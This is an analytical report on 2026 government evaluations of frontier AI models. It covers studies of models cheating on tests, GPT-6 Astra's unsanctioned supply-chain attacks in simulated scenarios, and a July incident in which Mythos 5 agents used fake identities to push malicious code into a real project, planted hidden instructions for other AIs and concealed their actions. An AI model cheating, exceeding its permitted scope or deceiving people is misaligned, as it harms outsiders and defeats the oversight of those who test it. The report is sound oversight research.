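The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Staff had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. It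 was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), so a higher limit would probably have raised its scores.

Journalists emphasized different parts of this. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* put the complete attack first and the missing defenders lower down. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought Anthropic's claim was still undecided because the institute could not determine whether the model threatened well-defended systems. Both readings are defensible, but the summary above Quinn's article, that the model was powerful on isolated tasks and struggled more with complex chains of attack, misses the main news, which is that the institute had reported "continued improvement" on the isolated puzzles and "significant improvement" on the chains.

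Other sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. In a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI described one of their arguments, which was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The institute's numbers support the comparison. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of the expert-level tasks (a little below its 73% in April, perhaps because the tasks or settings had changed). So Anthropic's lead on these tests lasted only weeks. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the ability is harmless, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and a short quiet period after a launch is little evidence of what attackers will eventually do.

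By May a newer version of Mythos had completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February the institute had cut its estimate of how long hacking abilities took to double from eight months to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. These results are decent evidence for Anthropic's claim that something important had changed, but weaker evidence that the change was unique to Anthropic.

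The institute's confirmation that Mythos Preview was a real advance was useful to Anthropic. The company relied on the institute's authority more visibly in June, when it printed the institute's conclusions about Mythos 5 at length in its system card. An honest evaluator can't prevent this, because its findings may suit the developer, but it can publish the limits of its tests and test competitors in the same way. The institute did both. It did not say whether Anthropic had been right to restrict Mythos Preview. It did advise organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

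### Five models that cheated

On 21 July the institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which was much less useful for marketing. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. Cheating in the institute's hacking puzzles included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the institute's staff wrote that the label did not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

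Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, from 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Each rate is based on 475 runs, so its margin of error is two to three percentage points, or more if the institute ran the same puzzles repeatedly. That is too large to rank OpenAI's three models against each other. Anthropic's two models seem to have cheated less often than OpenAI's, in about 8% of their combined runs compared with about 13%.

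The institute's staff did not comment on this difference between the companies. They wrote that more capable models did not cheat more often, and that the details of how a company trains a model probably matter a great deal. They had said in December 2025 that they did not intend to compare specific models or developers, but seven months later they published a chart that let anyone do so. The chart covered only two companies, so the finding that every model cheated gives no information about models from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

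The institute used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of the runs. It warned that this monitor may have missed some cases, so the cheating rates are lower bounds. Staff also read the records behind its published capability results and, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating had inflated those results.

The models did not reliably admit to cheating when the institute asked about what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which the institute thought might be a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning was only somewhat more useful. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access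 to their reasoning.

Oddly, the institute didn't name the model in its most dramatic example, which appears to be the security alert that OpenAI had described in its GPT-5.6 system card twelve days earlier. The institute's staff added that the model had been trying to get into their test system and could have succeeded against a less secure one. In this case, the company was more open than the government about which model was involved.

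Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have replied publicly to the study. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* quotes neither company, though it used stronger language than the institute had. Its reporter wrote that models "deceive their own users" to complete tasks, and blamed training techniques. The institute's staff noted that others had reported this kind of behaviour more than a year earlier, which might suggest that developers had been slow to deal with it. But in the same sentence they wrote that training it away "may not be easy", and they made no specific request of either company.

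### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated attacks

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, and on 28 September it published a technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches a target by putting malicious code into software that the target or other people rely on. Models had recently attempted such attacks on real people's software during tests, including a test run by the institute, and the institute wanted to find out how likely newer models were to do the same.

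The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios. In each, Astra had a difficult hacking challenge, a defined list of permitted targets, and internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other AI models, mainly Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the internet by inventing the response to everything Astra did, so Astra could not harm anyone. The institute also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking before it starts, to study the model's behaviour rather than the whole product's.

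Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. "Completed" is slightly too strong, since Souly and colleagues describe the most severe stage as an attempt to deliver malicious code, which the simulated owner of the software sometimes blocked. However, some runs reached their time limit before the model got that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from fewer scenarios.

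The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the absolute rate of 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone during ordinary work. The comparison with Sol is more informative, but it also has problems.

The instructions listed what was in scope without explicitly excluding everything else. To test how much this mattered, the institute added a sentence excluding everything else and repeated the ten scenarios in which Astra had behaved worst in early testing. The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clearer limits therefore removed most of the problem in those scenarios, but a model that attacks strangers' software in 8% of runs after an explicit instruction to stay within scope is still dangerous, even if the scenarios were unusually likely to elicit such behaviour.

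Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in the same ten scenarios. The reply was always the same automated message, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Some human employees might do the same if their manager gave that answer, but the institute responds that Astra sometimes identified the message as automated in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Astra also often attacked without asking. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

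The researchers thought the main limitation was simulation awareness, meaning that the model may behave differently because it suspects its surroundings are fake. Astra sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking, and it seemed to discuss the possibility of a simulation more often than the older models did. Some of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore reflect a better ability to notice simulations rather than a greater willingness to harm real people. Souly and colleagues acknowledged this but still found the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also wrong. For example, it dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters. They added that leaving the permitted scope is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the world is real, which is true but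 would matter much less if the model could reliably tell simulations from reality.

The report is fairly strong evidence that Astra, without its filters, would sometimes attack outsiders in this kind of situation, but weaker evidence that Astra is several times worse than Sol.

### What OpenAI said about Astra

OpenAI had reached almost the opposite conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's shorter safety overview also describes Astra as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

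Both sets of results could be accurate. A model can behave better than its predecessor on everyday programming but worse on a hacking challenge after every permitted approach has failed. The institute also looked for a rare and severe failure, while the figure from OpenAI's coding tasks is closer to an average. But a customer who read only OpenAI's claim that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope would not have expected the institute's findings. The researchers did not mention that claim in their report.

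OpenAI's system card had included results from an early version of the institute's test, so OpenAI disclosed the problem before the institute did. The researchers later made the test more realistic because Astra had too often recognised the simulation. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* highlighted the scope violations that independent tests had found and called OpenAI's comparison between the generations "unintentionally comical". Gooding was writing for Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks and so had a commercial interest in the subject.

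OpenAI does not appear to have answered the institute's 28 September report directly. It had already added to the card, on 9 September, that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The change log's first entry after the report is dated 29 September and is about a new product.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* goes further, saying that OpenAI suspended the launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for this reason. The article gives no evidence that the institute's report influenced the decision. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, attributed the suspension to OpenAI's internal safety tests. Those tests may have found similar behaviour, but that would not mean the institute's report caused the suspension.

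### Criticising a model and criticising a decision

The institute's language about models became harsher over the year. In April it called Mythos Preview a "step up", which could be read as praise. In September it called Astra's behaviour "concerning and risky" and named the model in the title. But in all three publications it judged only what models could do or what they did. It never wrote that a developer should have delayed a model, trained it differently before launch or kept it from the public.

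None of the three reports measured how well a company's safeguards worked, either. Souly and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of what they saw, but they had turned the filters off and did not test this. OpenAI disclosed the institute's most damaging finding about the company's safeguards that summer, the universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, in its own card.

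The institute has good reasons not to judge whether a model should have been released. For Astra, that depends on the strength of OpenAI's filters and monitoring, on how useful the model is to defenders, and on how much risk the public should accept. OpenAI had also added monitoring for misbehaviour to every outside use of Astra that involved tools, so customers received a different product from the one the institute tested. The institute is also not a regulator, and its staff must follow civil service rules.

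The institute's researchers were among the very few people outside OpenAI who had tested Astra before its release. If they thought OpenAI was about to make a mistake, the public would want to know, ideally before 3 September rather than 25 days afterwards. The published reports do not show whether anyone at the institute objected in private.

The institute may have stayed silent to protect its access. The Mythos report is some evidence against that, because an evaluator trying to please developers could easily have praised Anthropic for restricting its model, and the institute did not. Nor did it criticise OpenAI for releasing one. This is consistent with a general policy of not commenting on release decisions, though such a policy would also help the institute keep its access.

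The institute is more willing to tell developers what to do when it addresses all of them at once. Souly and colleagues concluded that isolating models from the outside world and monitoring them were "increasingly critical" for safe deployment. Two weeks later AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently needed, and described how it would work with industry to develop them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 simulated supply-chain scenarios, similar to those in the OpenAI test, that the institute built to study an Anthropic model.

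### Access after the Astra report

OpenAI gave the institute at least one more unreleased model. On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had gone on general sale about two weeks earlier. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a version from before the release. The institute could also still test without the safeguards, the kind of access evaluators find most useful and developers might be most tempted to withdraw.

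The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

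The institute again published long caveats, including one about its own mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The network also had no human or AI security team responding to the attack. As in April, the advice accompanying the results was for potential victims. This time it came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against riskier hacking requests, and that broader access required an extra security review.

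The terms of access may still have changed without any announcement. The institute had full access to GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, more than it had for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it is unclear whether this continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In August OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run higher-risk tests, but this was more than a month before the Astra report and so cannot have been a reaction to it. The institute also went without some models in September, and one later test is too little evidence that its relations with OpenAI were unaffected. The test does show that OpenAI did not stop providing models as soon as the institute published such unwelcome findings about one of them.

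## The UK institute's test incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing tried to attack real people and organisations over the internet. The institute stopped them on 28 July and published an incident report a week later. It had published unflattering results about its partners' models before, but this time it was partly to blame, so the report had to cover its own mistakes as well as the behaviour of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

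### What the agents did

The exercise compared an old cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which models practise attacks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Security Institute says that on the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed it.

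The institute then reviewed every run and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two, both in one run. Most of the 19 were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get its code into the project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. It also contacted people directly and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought some attempts had failed only narrowly.

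XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went outside the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with one of Sol's 35. The runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and account details for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The comparison between the two models is therefore weaker than it would be with independent runs, where chance alone would produce a gap this large in Mythos 5's disfavour only about 2% of the time.

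None of the agents escaped from the test environment. The institute had given them internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Customers cannot get the models without these classifiers.

Some of the instructions also mistakenly barred agents from the part of the network they needed for the intended solution, which made the task look impossible within the rules. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs in which it received these faulty instructions, according to XenoSpectrum. (These are not the 10 runs that involved actions on the live internet.) The institute thought near-impossible tasks probably push models towards more extreme methods, but said agents had also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

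### How the institute divided the blame

The institute's blog post lists four causes, of which only the agents' persistence is mainly about the models. The institute controlled the other three: it set a hard task with sometimes faulty instructions, allowed open internet access without monitoring designed for the test, and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. It wrote that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The admission is unusually direct for a government body, although the post does not identify who made the judgment.

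Other passages are more defensive. The institute called its settings "common practice" in the field and described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" that had found the problem through its own procedures. It did find the problem itself, but through general network monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. The institute also wrote that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", but this evaluation was not very well controlled, because it depended on a stranger to reject malicious code.

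The institute had been studying closely related problems for months. In March, AISI published a benchmark for testing whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and in April it described an agent that had worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it. These studies suggest that the institute's staff knew how resourceful an agent could be, but neither was about agents attacking strangers, so they don't prove that the institute should have predicted the incident.

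The institute was gentle with the developers. It named both models and gave the number of actions for each, but it did not write that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 badly or should have caught the behaviour earlier. It drew lessons for itself and other evaluators, but none for developers. It came closest to criticism when it explained why it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It wrote that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as people intend) needed such instructions. This is a reasonable point, though it could be either an excuse for the institute or a complaint about Mythos 5.

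An evaluator in this position has a reason to emphasize the model's new behaviour, which makes an accident look more like a discovery, and a reason to emphasize the test conditions, which protects companies whose cooperation it needs. The institute's post contains some of each emphasis, but the text alone doesn't show whether either motive affected it. Anthropic's later review of the records is a partial check, since its count of nine Mythos 5 runs is consistent with the institute's total of ten.

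### Publishing within a week

The institute published its report on 4 August, seven days after it discovered the incident. By comparison, customers probably waited about two months in 2025 to learn that the US centre had found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent. Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and had the affected users notified. It did not identify the targeted project, as The Record noted. The institute published before it fully understood the incident, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent knew its actions were real.

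The institute deserves some credit for this speed, but the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. The malicious code was on a public website, where an outside developer had already recognised it. Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July. On the same day as the institute's report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, a private security company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute would have looked much worse if it had stayed silent while the companies it tests disclosed their own incidents, and the story had come out later.

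SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that in Irregular's case, by contrast, customers made the public disclosures, and the company later said these traced back to one problem in a single test scenario. The commentary argues that testing contracts should let a customer find out, months later, whether a newly discovered fault affected its results. Such a right would also be useful to developers that rely on a government body, particularly if the fault changed how their models behaved.

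### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* quotes Anthropic's statement to Reuters: "We're grateful to the UK AISI for their leadership on this incident." Anthropic added that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test increasingly capable agents safely. The thanks may have been sincere, but the statement also directed attention to testing methods and away from Mythos 5. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reports that Anthropic also stressed that the test conditions differed from those of its products and said it had opened its own investigation.

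OpenAI made the same point about test conditions and wrote in a blog post that developers and outside evaluators needed to work together to improve testing standards. In these statements, neither company disputed the institute's facts or complained about publication.

Anthropic became more critical of its model in September, when it published an analysis of four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In July it had described three of these as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation. It now wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Mythos 5 had tended to explain away good evidence that it was on the real internet, and often continued when Anthropic made that evidence clearer. Anthropic concluded that its models had fallen short,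 a harsher judgment than any the institute had written about them in August.

Anthropic stated near the beginning of the September analysis that it did not cover the UK incident. Anthropic also wrote that in the four incidents it did cover, Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. The institute had reported both in the UK incident five weeks earlier, so someone who read only Anthropic's conclusions would get too favourable an impression of Mythos 5.

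### Two analyses in October

Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from one point in the original record, and the model started the GitHub attack in 83% of the reruns. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models did so in 0 to 13%. These figures apply only to a situation where the attack was already a likely next step, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would attack someone.

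To test whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood, the institute gave it a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often. It often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. In August the institute had left open how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. These results make an innocent misunderstanding much less plausible.

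Both organisations found that newer models did this much less, but they differed on why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, the institute could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. The institute published this view even though it is less useful for marketing. The disagreement is fairly small, however. Anthropic had written in September that two of its newer models took harmful actions in a replica of one of its own incidents only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. It said it was therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

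Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Its September tests on the most similar of its own incidents had been more mixed. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed it, because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal.

### Headlines, a minister and some errors

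The institute called its post "unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing", and most headlines also blamed the models. Axios wrote of models "hacking during testing". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* was more precise, since it named the model responsible for nearly all the actions. Mint named OpenAI first and wrote that both companies' agents had targeted real people, which is a poor description of what Sol did. According to iTnews, Sol registered accounts with several real internet services and used them in a failed attack on the simulated network.

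Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, blamed the institute, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. His account is closer to the institute's own list of causes than most headlines were, though the most serious attack was on an open-source project and its maintainer, not a company.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was less cautious than the institute. He told The Indian Express the next day that two leading models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions" and that the institute had caught them and "stopped it quickly". The institute had also described deception, but mainly by one Mythos 5 agent, and it had asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. The October results support his description of Mythos 5 better than the August evidence did, but they don't support the same description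 of Sol. Narayan did not mention that three days passed before anyone noticed, or that the institute admitted it should have reconsidered internet access sooner.

Some reports contained plain errors. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* said researchers had halted the exercise after around an hour, but that was the time between the alert and the shutdown. In October, Kumari described the two separate analyses as a "joint review", which hides the disagreement between the institute and Anthropic. The most important correction came from Anthropic, which withdrew its July claims about what its models had believed.

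### What the institute changed

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes it had promised to make before restarting them:

- tighter control of internet access;
- monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs;
- a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments.

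The institute had now made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. In August it had written that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The cyber tests were the exception because it wanted agents to have what a human attacker would have, so the agents most capable of doing damage had the fewest restrictions.

The institute called the work a first phase, and about two months after the incident it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluations. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The institute's study of Astra's simulated attacks was a much safer way to look for the same behaviour.

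The institute was also checking for similar earlier incidents, and iTnews reported in August that the institute had scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations. Such scans can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. It covered about 141,000 records but overlooked a set containing a fourth incident, from January 2026.

### Did the disclosure affect trust?

The developers' actions give little sign that they trusted the institute less. Anthropic thanked it publicly, and OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of later models. The institute could still read Mythos 5's raw reasoning for its October study, access a developer could have refused. That month Narayan also said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

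In August, Anthropic set new requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It described them in connection with its other incidents, which all involved tests built by one other partner. The UK incident may have contributed, but Anthropic did not say so. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September, but press reports attributed that to a request from the White House.

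The public's reaction is harder to judge. Willison's response shows that the institute lost some credibility with at least one informed reader by disclosing the incident, though others may have been reassured that a government body would publish its own mistakes. The institute said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. The two were still deciding what the review would cover in August, and it was still pending in late October.

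## Washington stops the US centre from publishing

Two months before the UK institute admitted its own mistakes in public, the Trump administration told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The evidence for that order comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal anonymously. No official appears to have confirmed it or explained it. Some of the events around it have better evidence:

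| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House asks Collin Burns, the centre's new director, to resign after four days | Press reports; no official reason |
| 5 May | The centre announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Official announcement |
| Later in May | The announcement disappears from the government's website | The removal itself was visible; unnamed sources say who ordered it |
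| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| July | The centre publishes two reports on Chinese models | Official publications |
| 20 July | Chris Fall, Burns's successor, resigns | A department spokesperson |
| August | The White House finishes a framework for testing models but does not release it | Press reports |
| By 8 November | Staff receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

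### Burns and the missing announcement

Collin Burns had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to run the centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Post reported in April that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Post reported that the White House acted after it realised where he had worked. It would be odd if the White House had not known this when he was hired.

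The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk because Anthropic refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. The Journal later wrote that some officials thought Burns's removal resulted from this dispute.

A director who used to work for a company he will be testing might go easy on it. But Burns had given up his shares, as Ian Hogarth did when he became chair of the UK institute, and Hogarth kept his post. The press reports also describe hostility to Anthropic more than fear of leniency. Whatever the motive, the episode probably made the job harder to fill, because the people best qualified to test frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that make them, and they now know that giving up their shares may not be enough.

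Chris Fall took over in late April. On 5 May he announced the new agreements, which meant all five major American developers were now giving the centre early access. He said they would help it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment." As of the day before, Anthropic's Mythos had reportedly prompted the administration to consider an executive order making such reviews mandatory.

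Later that month the announcement disappeared from the website. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed it without explanation. The Journal's sources said White House officials had told the centre to take it down while the executive order was being finished. Both accounts can be true, since the department runs the website and could have been following the White House's instruction.

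Removing the announcement hid little, because news organisations had already quoted it. There is no public evidence that the agreements ended. The deletion matters mainly as an early sign that the White House wanted to control the centre's public statements, even when the news was good for the companies and the administration.

### The order to stop

In June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order, the Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story named only one of these officials, Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

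By this account, the halt was an indefinite pause that covered only publication. The centre was still evaluating models and working with other agencies, but the Journal's sources thought that the loss of its public role had put its future in doubt. In July, Transformer judged that the centre had been "sidelined" but was not under threat, and two people familiar with the centre's work said that testing and research were continuing as before.

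Other accounts add little independent evidence of the order itself. Transformer stated it as fact without giving a source, and a congressman who asked about it in August cited the Journal and Transformer.

There is better evidence that testing continued. The Decoder reports that in July, for their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the British and American bodies tested closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, so developers were presumably still giving at least one of the two bodies special access.

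### The exception for Chinese models

The Kimi K3 report was one of two that appeared after the halt. The other was an assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) completed on 8 July and released on 17 July. It even included some information about named American models, rating GLM-5.2 close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities.

Nobody in government has explained why these reports were allowed to be published. The most likely reason is the president's own AI Action Plan, which directed the centre to study Chinese models and publish evaluations "as appropriate". A complete ban would have conflicted with that instruction, although "as appropriate" still lets officials withhold particular reports.

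Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to complain that the centre's new reports no longer included findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Such findings had been a prominent part of its first DeepSeek report in 2025.

He was right that the sections on political content had gone, but the June order is a poor explanation. The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro already lacked one, and it came out on 1 May, before the executive order and the deleted announcement. The centre may have dropped the subject for its own reasons, for example because it was short of staff or thought cyber abilities were more urgent.

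### What the public lost

The centre had never been very open about American models. Most of its evaluations were already secret before June, and the model assessments it published under the Trump administration were mainly about Chinese developers. The public therefore lost fewer existing reports than readers of the headlines might think. But the halt removed the prospect of reports on American models just as the centre had gained access to all the major developers and their models were becoming much better at hacking.

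The clearest example came that same month, when the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models. A published assessment could have helped outsiders judge whether the danger justified the decision. Without one, they had to rely on Anthropic's account, the UK institute's findings and what officials chose to tell reporters.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on 8 November, compares AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The comparison is useful but makes the AI testers' position look stronger than it is, because anyone can buy a car, but testers can get an unreleased model only from its developer.

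British reports make up for some of the loss. The UK institute has published detailed results on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which American customers can also read. But the same model may behave differently in different tests, so a second government's results would be a useful check. Americans also can't hold the UK institute to account, and it has no duty to look into the questions that matter most to them.

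### National security, rivalry or Anthropic?

The instruction to stop publishing fits a wider shift towards the security agencies. The executive order was a victory for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who had both wanted evaluations to give more weight to security. A national security memorandum from about the same time discussed threats from AI and mentioned security officials, but not the centre. As a civilian body, the centre could share findings with researchers and the public, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control.

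There is a real case for secrecy, because a report on how well an American model attacks networks may show foreign governments what American agencies can do, and a report on weak safeguards may help criminals choose a model. But the UK institute works with intelligence agencies too, and it published its findings on Mythos Preview within a week. The concern about criminals applies at least as strongly to the reports that Washington did allow. The GLM-5.2 assessment found that a model anyone can download would help build working attacks on software. National security may explain the halt, but it explains a policy of publishing about Chinese models and not American ones only if the main worry was revealing American abilities.

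The other explanation in the Journal's story is rivalry between offices. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluations. They were also annoyed that the executive order seemed to give a new group work that the centre was already doing. If they were right about the halt, it would have kept the centre from speaking for the government while others settled who was in charge. The officials who gave this account were presumably on the losing side, or sympathetic to it, so their account may make Cairncross look more ambitious than he was.

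Later events are at least consistent with it. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV noted that the list of participants included the Commerce Department but not the centre. The centre's staff could still have taken part through the department.

The feud with Anthropic explains Burns's removal much better than it explains the halt. If the administration had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, it could have published unflattering findings about the company's models, but a general halt blocked those too. The halt may have had several causes, and the people who ordered it may not have agreed on the reason.

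White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that "the entire administration is working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation. Her statement denied the claim of rivalry only in general terms and did not address whether the centre had received an order to stop publishing.

### The companies asked for a stronger centre

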